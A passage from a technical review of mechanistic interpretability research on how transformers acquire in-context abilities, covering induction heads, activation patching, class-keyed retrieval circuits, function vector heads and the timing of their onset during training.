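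The patch changes how much attention a head gives each token, but not the information it takes from that token. Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens and a head spreads its attention evenly, so the token it should copy gets a weight of 0.05. If the patch raises this weight to 0.9, that token contributes 18 times as much to the head's output. The earlier checkpoint could evidently use the extra information, so the missing part was the attention pattern.

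This is good causal evidence, but it doesn't identify which part of the model changed. A head's attention can also improve because earlier layers change, as in the "temple" example, and the patch supplies the final result of all those changes at once. Baherwani and colleagues also chose the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt they then tested, which tends to make the combined effect look large.

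For indirect object identification, Baherwani and colleagues show one head that resembles a name mover. It attended considerably to "John" before the onset and mostly to "Mary" afterwards, so it was already moving names and then began moving the right one. That would fit a composition in which the parts that steer the head form last, but nobody patched those parts separately. Baherwani and colleagues also didn't compare causal heads across tasks, so their experiments don't show whether copying and list continuation share any heads.

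### Different onsets within the copying task

When Baherwani and colleagues gave the same model several number strings to copy, it began to succeed on them at different training steps, even though the task has the same logical form for every string. This result, reported in an appendix, is the closest to Piaget's décalage, in which a child reasons correctly about the amount of clay before its weight, although the logical form is the same.

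They then asked whether the model used the same heads each time. For each string they found the 16 causal heads at that string's own onset, and for pairs of strings they divided the number of heads in both sets by the number in either. With random sets, the expected overlap is about

*K* / (2*N* − *K*),

where *K* is 16 and *N* is the number of heads left after the removal of attention sinks. In the models with 410 million parameters, the mean overlap was 0.229, against 0.048 for random sets. That means about six shared heads out of 16, where chance would give between one and two.

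| Training run (410 million parameters) | Shared heads, of 16 | Overlap | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 10 | 0.455 | 0.060 |
| Seed 4 | 8 | 0.333 | 0.054 |
| Seed 5 | 7 | 0.280 | 0.073 |
| Seed 1 | 5 | 0.185 | 0.031 |
| Seed 6 | 4 | 0.143 | 0.039 |
| Seed 7 | 4 | 0.143 | 0.034 |
| Seed 9 | 2 | 0.067 | 0.048 |

The runs varied widely around the mean. In the default run, most of the causal heads were the same across strings, while in seed 9 the overlap was barely above chance. The other three runs were left out because they failed on at least one string, although all ten had passed the original single-prompt test.

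Baherwani and colleagues speculate that a model has separate circuits for copying and for deciding when to copy. It might learn the copying operation once, but learn to apply it to different strings at different times. The overlap in heads doesn't settle this, partly because their method picks out heads whose attention changed between two neighbouring checkpoints. If a head already attended correctly to the second string before the model could copy it, the patch would make no difference and the head would not count as causal. A high overlap therefore means that the same heads changed again, on the second string, after they had begun to work on the first.

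In the runs with high overlap, the heads' attention on the harder string was still improving at its onset. This counts against one simple version of the task-demands explanation, in which the heads already attend to the right token in every string and only need to raise its score more. The sudden onset also counts against it. If the correct number competes with one other token and its score is 5 units lower, its probability is about 0.7%. Its score must rise by about 5.4 units for that probability to reach 60%. A head that raised the score by half a unit every 1,000 steps would take about eleven checkpoints to do this, whereas the 410-million-parameter model did it in one.

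But a head might attend to the right place in one string and the wrong place in another for two reasons. The model may not yet treat the second string as something to copy, as conjectured, which would be a composition of subcircuits. Or the second string may be harder to match, for example because it contains the same number several times, which would be a task demand. One could separate these explanations by varying how often numbers recur while keeping the cues that a repetition is under way. One could also look for a component whose output, patched in from a later checkpoint, makes the copying heads start copying a string they had not copied before.

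Some indirect evidence suggests that different cues can trigger repetition. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) compares models that start repeating after ordinary text with models that repeat because the prompt contains a repeating pattern. It finds that several mechanisms can produce the same repetition, and that heads contribute differently to the first few repeats than to later ones. These findings come from fully trained models, so they can't show whether a model learns when to copy after it learns how.

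### Training on synthetic data first

Baherwani and colleagues also tried to move the onsets, which is a better test of a shared cause than observing them. They briefly trained models with 160 million parameters on artificial sequences before any language. One kind of sequence, totaling about 30 million tokens, was made of interleaved brackets that all have to close. The other, totaling 164 million tokens, came from neural cellular automata, in which cells change state by a rule that the model must work out from earlier states. They then trained the models on 10 billion tokens of web text (5,000 steps) with the Pythia settings and tested them every ten steps.

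Both kinds of synthetic data made in-context repetition appear earlier in all four seeds, even after counting the extra tokens, but they did not consistently do so for list continuation. Indirect object identification appeared in one seed after training on cellular automata, but not in the matching runs without that training. No model learned to copy the number string within the 5,000 steps.

If the repetition heads were the last component list continuation needed, it should have started earlier when repetition did. Some other component probably formed last, perhaps the one that turns one number into the next. The result is equally consistent with list continuation combining the repetition heads with another component and with it never depending on those heads. Ablating the heads would distinguish the two explanations. The evidence that earlier repetition has no effect on list continuation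 is also rather weak, because there were only four seeds and the runs varied so much.

### Context length and the onset of repetition

Repetition itself has an onset to explain. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derived it for a simplified two-layer transformer. The model sees *N* pairs, each an item followed by its label, and then one of the items again, and has to give that item's label. They proved that in an idealized setting the weights can only develop along 19 directions, whatever the size of the model. Experiments showed that three of these are enough for an induction head:

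- γ controls how strongly the model outputs what the second layer retrieves.
- β controls how strongly the final item attends to a label that carries a matching item.
- α controls how strongly each label attends to the item just before it.

α, β and γ all start at zero, and Muşat and colleagues count each as having emerged when it reaches 1/2. They proved that γ emerges first, in a time proportional to *N*, followed by β and then α, each in a time proportional to *N*². The complete induction head therefore takes time proportional to *N*² to form.

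The square comes from two dilutions. At first each layer spreads its attention evenly over about 2*N* tokens. The correct label makes up only about 1/(2*N*) of what the second layer retrieves, and the mark that tells this layer which label is correct is equally faint. The benefit of a slightly larger β depends on both, so once γ has settled near 1, β grows at a rate of roughly

2 × 1/(2*N*) × 1/(2*N*) = 1/(2*N*²).

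It then needs about *N*² units of training time to reach 1/2, which is 64 units for 8 pairs and 256 for 16. Once β has grown, a sharper α quickly lowers the loss, and the circuit forms abruptly.

The three parts form in an order that matches the patching results. In this model, the output part is ready before either layer has learned where to attend, so supplying the attention patterns early would be enough to produce the answer. However, the proof relies on strong assumptions: all weights start at exactly zero, only the three parameters can change, the inputs are perfectly distinct from each other, and the correct pair is always the last one.

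Small transformers with fewer restrictions behave similarly. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, trained them on a similar recall task and defined onset as the point when accuracy reached 5%. Onset time grew in proportion to the number of pairs raised to the power 2.25, so doubling the pairs made onset take nearly five times as long. Repeating the relevant item within the context made learning up to four times faster, but too much repetition taught the models shortcuts, such as choosing the most frequent label.

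Baherwani and colleagues found a similar effect of length with ordinary cellular automata, where each cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous state. With 512 cells per state, the models made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When they biased the attention towards the right three cells, progress began after about 100 steps at any length. The comparison with induction is loose because the right cells are always at the same distance in this task, whereas an induction head has to find its target by content.

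Aoyama and colleagues seem to contradict all this, because longer contexts brought induction heads forward in their language models when they counted updates of the weights. Their equation for tokens, rewritten for updates, is

*U* = *e*^13.26 / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62),

again for *B* stretches of *C* tokens per update. The averages over three seeds for models with *B* = 16 show how updates and tokens move in opposite directions:

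| Length of each stretch (tokens) | Updates before onset | Tokens before onset |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 256 | 6,700 | 28 million |
| 1,024 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 2,048 | 2,900 | 94 million |

Each sequence in the recall tasks has only one query, so a longer sequence adds only distractors. In ordinary text, a model predicts every token, so a longer sequence provides more predictions per update and more repeated pairs to learn from. Aoyama and colleagues think these advantages outweigh the difficulty of searching a longer sequence until the advantages level off. In one series of runs, the onset appeared to move later again at the longest contexts, which fits this explanation, but they regard it as only plausible.

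The effect of batch size is less settled. In the equation, a batch four times as large means about 40% fewer updates before the prefix-matching score first rises. *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) reports that three models with different batch sizes all learned basic copying after around 38,000 updates. Batch size may not affect the timing of the score's first rise and the timing of copying in the same way.

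For Pythia's batch and context size, the equation predicts that induction heads start to form at about step 390. The 160-million-parameter models that Baherwani and colleagues trained with those settings still could not copy the number string at step 5,000. If the prediction holds for their training text, these models had induction heads for more than 4,600 steps before they could pass a test of literal copying.

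### Whether larger models learn earlier

Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models acquire these abilities earlier on average. In contrast, Aoyama and colleagues found that size had no detectable effect on when induction heads form in 35 models, including Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their 95% interval still allows for a modest effect, since a model ten times as large could form the heads after anywhere from 0.74 to 1.33 times as many updates.

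Most of the conflict comes from the teams dating different events. Aoyama and colleagues fitted three straight segments to the curve of the prefix-matching score and took the point where it first turns upward. Baherwani and colleagues took the point where the right answer scored higher than every other token. Suppose two models both start to form induction heads at step 400, but the larger one gives the right answer at step 2,000 and the smaller one at step 20,000. The first method would give the same date for both models, while the second would give dates that differ tenfold.

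Aoyama and colleagues saw a small gap of this kind in their own runs. Accuracy on repeated random tokens rose slightly later than the prefix-matching score, because accuracy doesn't change when the correct token climbs from last place to second. But the different criteria can't be the whole explanation, because model size again made no detectable difference when they dated the first rise in accuracy. Their test averaged over many random tokens, and their smallest model had 50 million parameters. Baherwani and colleagues instead used one prompt per task and included models with 14 million and 31 million parameters, the range in which some runs never learned to copy.

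For a given batch and context size, the onset of induction heads typically varied by no more than about 16% between Aoyama and colleagues' three seeds, whereas string copying began at points scattered across training. Van der Wal and colleagues cite earlier work on Pythia by Curt Tigges and colleagues, who saw induction heads, name movers and several other kinds of head form between about 2 and 10 billion tokens, whatever the model's size. The components seem to form on a fairly regular schedule, unlike the abilities that researchers credit to them.

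Baherwani and colleagues attribute the advantage of larger models to their greater number of heads, since each head is another chance to learn a useful attention pattern. Adding heads lowered the final loss in their synthetic tasks. But if this were true of every pattern, induction heads should also form earlier in larger models. Repeated pairs may be so common in ordinary text that even a small model learns induction quickly, with extra heads mattering only for patterns that are useful less often. The attention patterns needed to copy a particular string of numbers, or to choose between two names, could well be among these.

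## Few-shot classification

In few-shot classification, a model reads several labeled items and then has to label a new one. The right label is already in the prompt, so an induction head could copy it. But the new item is usually not an exact repeat of an earlier one, so the model also has to work out which earlier items it resembles. Researchers first studied how models learn this in small transformers trained only on this task.

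### Small transformers that learn to label items

Reddy (2023), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, trained a two-layer transformer to label an item after seeing eight other items, each followed by one of 32 possible labels. The items were lists of numbers, and items of the same class differed only by a little random noise. Some sequences used new classes with random labels, so the network could find the answer only in the context.

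Accuracy on these sequences rose in two stages. First the network slowly learned to guess one of the eight labels in the context instead of any of the 32, which raised the chance of a correct guess from about 3% to 12.5%. Then an induction head formed and accuracy jumped to 100%.

Reddy explained the jump with a simplified model. It has the same three quantities as the later model by Muşat and colleagues: α for each label's attention to its item, β for the final item's attention to the matching label, and γ for the output. With *N* pairs in the context, the score of the correct label exceeds that of any other label in the context by

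*z* = γ × (*e*^*y* − 1) / (*e*^*y* + 2*N*), where *y* = β × *e*^α / (*e*^α + *N*).

The three quantities are nested, with α inside *y* and *y* inside *z*, so each has little effect without the others. With *N* = 8 and β = 5, the correct label's advantage is only 4% of γ if α is 0, but 87% of γ if α is 5. While γ is 0, improving α or β has no effect.

At the start of training, when α, β and γ are all 0, only γ can lower the loss. With *L* possible labels and *N* pairs in the context, the slope of the loss is (*L* − *N*)/(*L*(2*N* + 1)), or about 0.044 for 32 labels and 8 pairs. This slope arises because guessing among the labels in the context is an easy way to lower the loss. Once γ has grown enough, α and β rise quickly.

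If every label appears in every context, *L* equals *N*, so such guessing gains nothing and the slope is zero. Reddy tried this with eight labels, and only two of six runs learned the task. The crude early guessing therefore helped the induction head to form. Reddy suggested, but did not test, that simple in-context skills might speed up the learning of harder ones in large models in the same way.

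One change can come before another in training without contributing to it. Before the jump, the final item also began to attend more to labels than to items, which looks like a first step towards attending to the right label. But when Reddy prevented this in a small version of the network, the jump still occurred. Muşat and colleagues similarly found that the head formed slightly sooner when they trained only α, β and γ and held the other sixteen quantities in their model at zero.

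Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested such dependencies more directly in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* by "clamping", or fixing one part of the circuit at its ideal output from the start of training while the network learned the rest. The network received two labeled handwritten characters and had to label a third from the same class as one of them. Without clamping, accuracy stayed at 50% while the network guessed between the two labels, then rose to 99.99%.

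| Part supplied from the start | What the network still had to learn | Course of learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | The whole circuit | A plateau, then a change lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Almost the whole circuit | Much the same |
| The whole first layer | Matching and copying | A sharper change, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | The first layer and matching | A short plateau, then a change lasting about 50,000 iterations |
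| The first layer and matching | Copying | Smooth |
| The first layer and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |

Singh and colleagues concluded that the sudden change came from three parts that each improve smoothly. If the network's success depends on the product of their strengths, no part seems to achieve much until all three have improved. For example, raising all three strengths from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the product from 0.001 to 0.125.

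Adding more classes to the data delayed only matching, while adding more labels delayed only copying. Two versions of the same task can therefore have different onsets even though both use the same circuit, because each makes a different part of it harder to learn. This is a clear example of task demands affecting when an ability appears, and dating the induction head as a whole could not have distinguished the two delays.

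Two of their other results matter for studies of larger models. Accuracy stayed at about 98% when they ablated the strongest induction head, and also when they ablated every second-layer head except that one, so an ablation can make an important head look unnecessary. Copying seemed to arrive suddenly when they tracked it across the checkpoints of an ordinary run, but clamping showed that it develops smoothly on its own. Checkpoints therefore show the order in which parts appear, but not which part was delaying the others.

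### Tasks whose answer is not in the prompt

In both of these studies, the network only had to copy a label. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) removed that possibility. Their network learned three tasks, each of which gave its own labels to the same 64 classes of item. In each sequence, the network saw four items labelled according to one task, then had to predict the label of an item that was not among them. Similarly, a model given "Japan: yen, Mexico: peso, Poland:" has to recognize that the answer should be a currency and not a capital. The examples only indicate which task applies, so the answer has to come from the network's weights.

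Accuracy now rose in three steps, and the attention pattern changed at each one:

1. At 30–40%, the network ignored the examples and guessed among the three labels it had learned for the item.
2. At about 75%, it also attended to the labels in the examples, but not to which item each belonged to.
3. At 100%, each label attended to the item before it in the first layer, and the final item attended to these combined pairs in the second.

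The second step seems puzzling, since labels alone should say little about the task. Minegishi and colleagues explained it with a simpler case that has two tasks, *K* classes and a different label for each class. Suppose the final item's label is A in one task and B in the other. If B appears in the examples, some other item must have that label in the current task, so the answer is A. The wrong label is among the four examples with probability 4/(*K* − 1), and otherwise the network has to guess. Their formula for the accuracy simplifies to

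½ + 2/(*K* − 1),

which is 79% for 8 classes and 56% for 32. Networks restricted to this attention pattern matched the prediction closely.

This strategy still works with the labels shuffled among the examples. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that a similar circuit could explain an earlier finding that random labels only slightly reduce the performance of large language models, but they did not look for the circuit in a model that shows this effect.

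The first layer of the final circuit does the same job as the previous-token head in an induction circuit. When the researchers used only one task and put the final item among the examples, an ordinary induction head formed in a single step. Copying and task inference can therefore share a component, as the composition explanation requires. However, the researchers trained a separate network for each ability, so they could not measure a lag between the two abilities.

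The three steps also did not build on each other. When Minegishi and colleagues supplied only the last attention pattern from the start, the network's accuracy rose to 100% in one jump, without passing through the first two steps. The earlier circuits were shortcuts that appeared first because the network could learn them quickly. The data also determined which circuits appeared. With 128 or 256 classes, the network skipped the second step, and with sixteen or more examples, it learned in a single step. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found a related pattern in transformers trained on sequences from Markov chains, where each symbol's probability depends on the symbols before it. Different subcircuits produced different phases, and one transition depended on which subcircuit the network learned faster.

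Accuracy can also hide these changes. With two or more heads per layer, accuracy rose smoothly because some heads ignored the context while others learned to use it, but the attention patterns of individual heads still shifted abruptly. A language model has hundreds of heads, so its few-shot accuracy could rise smoothly even as new circuits form.

### One prompt through a language model

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) traced few-shot classification in three language models with three to four billion parameters: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The labels were mostly arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar", so the models could not have learned in advance which label went with which kind of sentence.

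One of their prompts has four examples. A sentence about an omelet and one about pancakes are labelled "foo", and praise for a film and for something to read is labelled "bar". The prompt ends with "The steak rested before it was sliced" and an arrow, after which the model should answer "foo". In Qwen3-4B, the main steps are these:

1. About twenty **writer heads** in the middle layers attend from each label back to its sentence and add a mark for the sentence's class. The "foo" after the omelet sentence now carries its own identity and a mark for food.
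2. Sixteen heads in early layers detect that a label has occurred before. Later heads collect this signal at the final arrow, where it acts as a **gate** that allows the labels to be read.
3. Two heads write the class of the steak sentence at the final arrow.
4. About ninety **reader heads** in the upper layers compare this class with the marks on the labels, attend to the two occurrences of "foo" and copy that label.
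5. About two dozen **brake heads** lower the probability of the most recent label. In this prompt that label is "foo", so they work against the correct answer.

Later heads and MLPs then turn most of what the readers collected into a prediction.

The evidence comes mainly from activation patching between prompts that differ in one place. Gao and Gao scored each prompt by its margin, the correct label's log-probability minus the wrong label's. A margin of 2 nats means that the correct label is about seven times as likely as the wrong one.

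Exchanging "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt affected the eight most selective readers through the information that these heads copy from the labels. Patching that information moved the margin by −2.16 nats, while patching the keys, which determine where the heads attend, moved it by +0.56, in the wrong direction. Replacing one example's sentence with a sentence from the other class had its effect through the keys (−0.55) rather than the copied information (+0.10). A different sentence from the same class changed the margin by only 0.08. The label's identity and its sentence's class are therefore both represented at the label, but the identity affects what the heads copy and the class affects where they attend.

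Ablating twenty reader heads lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while ablating twenty random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. Ablating any single reader changed the margin by at most 0.09 nats. Ablating the brakes nearly tripled the margin, but it also made the model favour whichever label came last. The readers attend more to later examples, and the brakes compensate for this.

The gate is easier to understand from the way a reader divides its attention. Let *N* be the number of labels in the examples, *M* the number whose class matches the final sentence, *S* the score of a matching label and *F* the score of the prompt's first token, where readers put attention they don't use for labels. If the other labels score 0 and the rest of the prompt is negligible, the share of attention on matching labels is

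*M* × *e*^*S* / (*M* × *e*^*S* + *N* − *M* + *e*^*F*).

Suppose that *N* is 4, *M* is 2, *S* is 2 and *F* is 3.5. The matching labels then get about 30% of the attention. In one reader, adding the gate signal to a prompt without repeated labels lowered the first token's relative score by 3.25. The same drop here raises the matching labels' share to about 82%, although the reader distinguishes matching labels from others no better than before.

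The gate may explain why one example per class is rarely enough. Gao and Gao report that the correct label was retrieved about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60–80% with two and 96% with six. Ablating the sixteen repeat detectors removed only about half of the difference in the gate signal between prompts with and without repeated labels, and the source of the other half is unknown. The gate differs between models. When no label repeated, Qwen3-4B still gave a label on 10% of prompts and Llama-3.2-3B on 67%.

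### Induction heads keyed on a class

Gao and Gao call the readers "induction heads keyed on a class" because the two circuits work in the same way. An ordinary induction circuit marks "cup" with the word before it. Here, the writers mark the label "foo" as following a sentence about food. After another sentence about food, the readers find the label with that mark and copy it. Only the matching is approximate, as with the rhyme-matching head in Claude Haiku 3.5.

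The phrase describes what the readers do and doesn't imply that the same heads also complete repeated random tokens. In Llama-3.2-3B, ablating the sixteen heads with the highest induction scores raised the margin by about a nat, because those heads had been keeping the readers' attention on the first token. If classification relied mainly on the heads that are best at literal induction, ablating them should have made it worse. Some of the many readers may still do both jobs, but the result suggests that training builds two circuits of the same design rather than one set of heads whose use it slowly extends.

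The first part of the circuit differs too. A previous-token head only has to attend one position back, while a writer head has to extract the class of a whole sentence, which it can do only if earlier layers have already computed it. Gao and Gao tested classes that the models do not represent in an easily readable form, such as the parity of a word. More examples did not help. When they manually added a class mark to both the matching labels and the final sentence, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. Adding it to only one of the two had almost no effect.

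This comes close to the patching test for composition, since the components that read the mark could use it even though the model had failed to produce it. However, the researchers gave the model a good deal of help by marking the matching labels, which showed it which examples were relevant. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (2024) reports a dependency in the other direction, in which a model must be able to retrieve labels from the context before it can classify with labels such as "foo" and "bar".

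A comparison of model sizes supports a different explanation for one harder version of the task. Gao and Gao used meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", and then exchanged them, so that animals were labelled "food". The examples now pull towards one answer and the meaning of the words towards the other. Comparing the two versions gives the strength of each pull in nats:

| Qwen3 model | Pull of the examples | Pull of the words' meaning | Margin with exchanged labels |
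|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | +0.14 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | +0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | +1.05 |

All four models have readers, brakes and a working gate. With exchanged labels, the smallest model does no better than chance because the pull of the examples is about equal to the opposing pull, and the largest succeeds because the pull of the examples is stronger. A change in this balance is enough to produce the ability without any new kind of part, as task demands would predict. Because the comparison is between four finished models rather than four stages of one model, it doesn't show that this change produces the ability during training.

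### The order of onset in OLMo-2

To see how the circuit develops, Gao and Gao tested six checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model and five of the seven-billion-parameter model. They used thirty pairs of four-example prompts. One prompt in each pair had two labels that appeared twice each, and the other had four labels that appeared once each.

The three behaviours of interest were copying a repeated label, withholding a label when none had repeated, and class-keyed retrieval. Class-keyed retrieval was defined as a positive margin for the correct label on the prompts without repeats.

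| Behaviour | OLMo-2 1B | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated label | Present at the first checkpoint (21 billion tokens) | Present at the first checkpoint (42 billion tokens) |
| Withholding a label | Appeared between 315 and 839 billion tokens | Present at the first checkpoint |
| Class-keyed retrieval | Never appeared, up to 4 trillion tokens | Appeared by 630 billion tokens |

In the 1B model, 63%, 73% and 60% of prompts without repeats still received a label at the first three checkpoints, then 13%, 3% and 17% at the last three. The margin for the correct label was negative throughout, between −3.5 and −0.5 nats. In the 7B model, the share of these prompts that received a label was already down to 17% at the first checkpoint. The margin had reached +0.86 nats by 630 billion tokens, with 67% accuracy, and was +0.72 nats at the last checkpoint.

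Gao and Gao describe this as a fixed order of copying, then withholding, then class-keyed retrieval. Neither model shows the whole order, so it combines results from both and assumes that they develop in the same way. The 1B model copies before it withholds and never reaches class-keyed retrieval. The 7B model reaches class-keyed retrieval last, but it could already copy and withhold when the measurements began, so its results don't show which of those came first.

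The 1B model's drop from 18 prompts in 30 to 4 is too large to be an accident of sampling, even with so few prompts. The 7B model's 67% is less certain, because it is only 20 correct out of 30, and random guessing between two labels would do at least that well about 5% of the time. The positive margin at the last checkpoint makes chance a less likely explanation, but the date of 630 billion tokens is rough.

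A more serious problem is that Gao and Gao measured class-keyed retrieval on prompts without repeated labels, where the gate should be closed. A model could have acquired working readers earlier and used them only when labels repeated. The 1B model's negative margins are also odd, because a model that ignored class and had no other bias would average about zero. Something else was pushing this model towards the wrong label and may have hidden a weak ability to match classes.

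Size alone probably does not explain the 1B model's failure, since Qwen3 has readers at 0.6 billion parameters and gives the correct label a small positive margin on twelve-example prompts. Pythia-1.4B was at chance at all six checkpoints that Gao and Gao tested, so its results give no evidence about the order, but they do suggest that induction heads are not sufficient for classification. According to Aoyama and colleagues' equation, Pythia's induction heads start to form very early, which leaves nearly all of training for a slow spread from copying to classification. However, Pythia saw only about 300 billion tokens, and even the 7B model may have needed more.

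Results on ordinary classification datasets are less orderly. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) found that classification with abstract labels improves with model size and the number of examples, and improves more on simpler tasks. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) used sixteen datasets to track two abilities during the training of Pythia, OLMo-7B and several other models. The study used random labels to test whether a model recognizes a familiar task, and arbitrary symbols to test whether it learns the labels from the examples.

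Both accuracies fluctuated, and in some models they moved in opposite directions in more than half of the intervals between checkpoints. Wang and colleagues interpret this as competition, but two unrelated scores that fluctuate would also move in opposite directions about half the time. The fluctuations matter more here because if an ability can weaken after it appears, an onset estimated from five or six checkpoints may be wrong.

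### Whether the order follows from the circuit

Gao and Gao argue that copying, withholding labels and matching classes had to develop in that order, because a gate is useless until the model can copy, and the model cannot match classes until the writers have stored them. They are right that the readers need the stored classes. But this does not imply that a model must be able to withhold labels before it can match classes, and another of their experiments shows that it need not.

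A transformer with only 3.4 million parameters learned an artificial version of the task abruptly, between 8,000 and 30,000 training steps. Each "sentence" in this version was three words that shared exactly one hidden class, and the labels changed with every prompt. The network had class marks on the labels and one or two readers in its last layer, but no gate. It answered equally well whether or not labels repeated, with a margin of about 10 nats.

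In that training data, reading the labels always helped. Gao and Gao then changed the prompts without repeated labels so that the correct answer was an unpredictable new label, and reading the labels no longer helped on those prompts. Four of five runs learned this version, and all four developed a gate. The margin was about 9 nats on prompts with repeated labels and about 2 on the others. In two runs, pushing the network's internal state towards "no repeat" cut the margin on repeated-label prompts from 9 to about 1, while random pushes of the same size cut it only to 6 or 7.

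The model therefore learns the gate in response to its training data, not as a step towards classification. Ordinary text seldom contains labelled examples, so training on it favours learning when not to copy. A model may learn this before or after it learns to match classes. OLMo-2 may start withholding early because doing so often improves its predictions on ordinary text.

The remaining case for composition concerns the lag between copying and class-keyed retrieval. Patching the finished models supports composition well, because it separates the writers' contribution from the readers' and shows that both are necessary. The OLMo-2 checkpoints are compatible with composition but do not show which part developed last. It may have been the writers, the layers that work out a sentence's class, or the readers. The readers may even have been present earlier but too weak to outweigh other influences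 on the model's output, in which case much of the lag would be due to task demands.

The 7B model would allow a direct test, since it fails at 42 billion training tokens and succeeds by 630 billion. A researcher could take the class information stored at the labels and at the final sentence in the later checkpoint and patch it into the earlier one. If the earlier model then classified the final sentence correctly, the heads that match this information must already have been working, and the model had been missing the information itself.

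## Few-shot word tasks and function vector heads

In many few-shot word tasks, unlike classification, the answer is not in the prompt. Given "Japan: Tokyo, Peru: Lima, Egypt: Cairo, France:", the model has to infer from the examples that it should name a capital, then retrieve "Paris" from its weights.

A few attention heads seem to supply the information about which task to do. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, identified them with a form of activation patching:

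1. They ran the model on many country–capital prompts and averaged each head's output at the last token. The final country differed between prompts, so the average mostly reflects what the prompts had in common.
2. They shuffled the answers, as in "Japan: Cairo, Peru: Tokyo, Egypt: Lima, France:", so that the examples no longer showed a consistent task.
3. They ran the model on the shuffled prompt, replaced one head's output with its average from step 1, and measured how much the probability of "Paris" rose.

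The function vector score of a head is this rise, averaged over tasks and prompts:

FV score = average of [*P*(correct answer with the head's output replaced) − *P*(correct answer)].

If "Paris" has a probability of 0.10 after the shuffled examples and 0.16 after the replacement, the head scores 0.06 on that prompt. The heads with the highest scores are called function vector heads (FV heads). A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task.

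In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, adding vectors built from just ten heads to prompts without examples raised accuracy on six word tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, counting only questions the model could answer when given ten examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary prose. GPT-J normally continued "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips, but adding the country–capital vector changed the answer to Amsterdam.

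Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, so later parts of the model must use it to find the answer. The country–capital vector also does more than make capitals likely in general. Decoded directly into words, it favours names such as Moscow, Bangkok and Paris, but when Todd and colleagues built another vector that favoured the same hundred words, it reached only 58% accuracy, compared with 83% for the original.

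Function vector (FV) heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples, as induction heads would. Some also behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens. An experiment that removes induction heads could therefore also remove some FV heads.

### The earlier case for induction heads

Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, estimated how much each of the 4,608 heads in Meta's OPT-66B model contributed to 14 language tasks. They could remove about 70% of the heads with little loss of accuracy. The heads that mattered tended to include the induction heads. Removing the least important 20% of heads left most of the model's total prefix-matching score intact, and the total fell sharply only after 40% were removed. This overlap is only a correlation, because Bansal and colleagues did not remove the induction heads as a group.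 They concluded that other heads could also support in-context learning.

Crosbie and Shutova did remove them, and compared the result with removing random heads from the same layers. In a second experiment, they left the heads in place but blocked their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. These are the accuracies for Llama-3-8B when they intervened on the 1% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores:

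| Task (number of examples) | Intact model | Induction heads removed | Induction attention blocked | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing sequences such as X H X H (10) | 91.3% | 59.7% | 65.3% | 85.9% |
| Recognizing sequences such as V D D D (10) | 91.5% | 67.9% | 68.7% | 86.5% |
| Classifying word pairs, two labels (10) | 99.4% | 96.2% | 97.3% | 99.3% |
| Classifying word pairs, four labels (20) | 78.3% | 55.2% | 59.8% | 76.5% |

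Blocking the attention did almost as much damage as removing the heads, which Crosbie and Shutova took as evidence that the heads contribute by matching and copying. But every label in these prompts follows a colon, and the model answers after a colon, so the block also kept the heads from reading the labels when the model answered. FV heads read the same positions, so the block would have disabled any FV heads in the group too.

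### Ablation with exclusion

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function vector (FV) heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and one Llama 2 model. In each model, they took the 2% of heads with the highest induction scores and the 2% with the highest FV scores. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. But the scores were correlated. In most models, the heads in each group scored higher on the other group's measure than about 90–95% of all heads.

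This correlation can make ablations of many heads misleading. Suppose that an FV head in Pythia-6.9B, which has 1,024 heads, has the 70th highest induction score. Removing the top 2% of heads by induction score (about 20) would leave it in place, but removing the top 10% (about 100) would remove it too. The resulting loss of accuracy would look like evidence for induction even if it came from removing the FV head.

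Yin and Steinhardt used ablation with exclusion to separate the effects of induction heads and function vector (FV) heads. To remove a given number of induction heads, they ablated those with the highest induction scores, skipping any head in the top 2% by FV score. They removed FV heads the same way, skipping the top 2% by induction score. They then measured few-shot accuracy with ten examples per prompt on 19 tasks they had not used to find the FV heads.

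Without exclusion, removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, and removing FV heads reduced it even more. With exclusion, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing FV heads from them still reduced it substantially. The gap between induction and FV heads grew with model size, and in the 70-million-parameter model their effects were similar. Induction heads generally mattered more for the token-loss difference, which helps explain why Olsson and colleagues' measurements had favoured them.

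The experiment shows that a fully trained model can do these tasks without most of its induction heads if it keeps its best FV heads. It doesn't show how heads that score high on both measures contribute, because the experiment always excludes them from the induction group.

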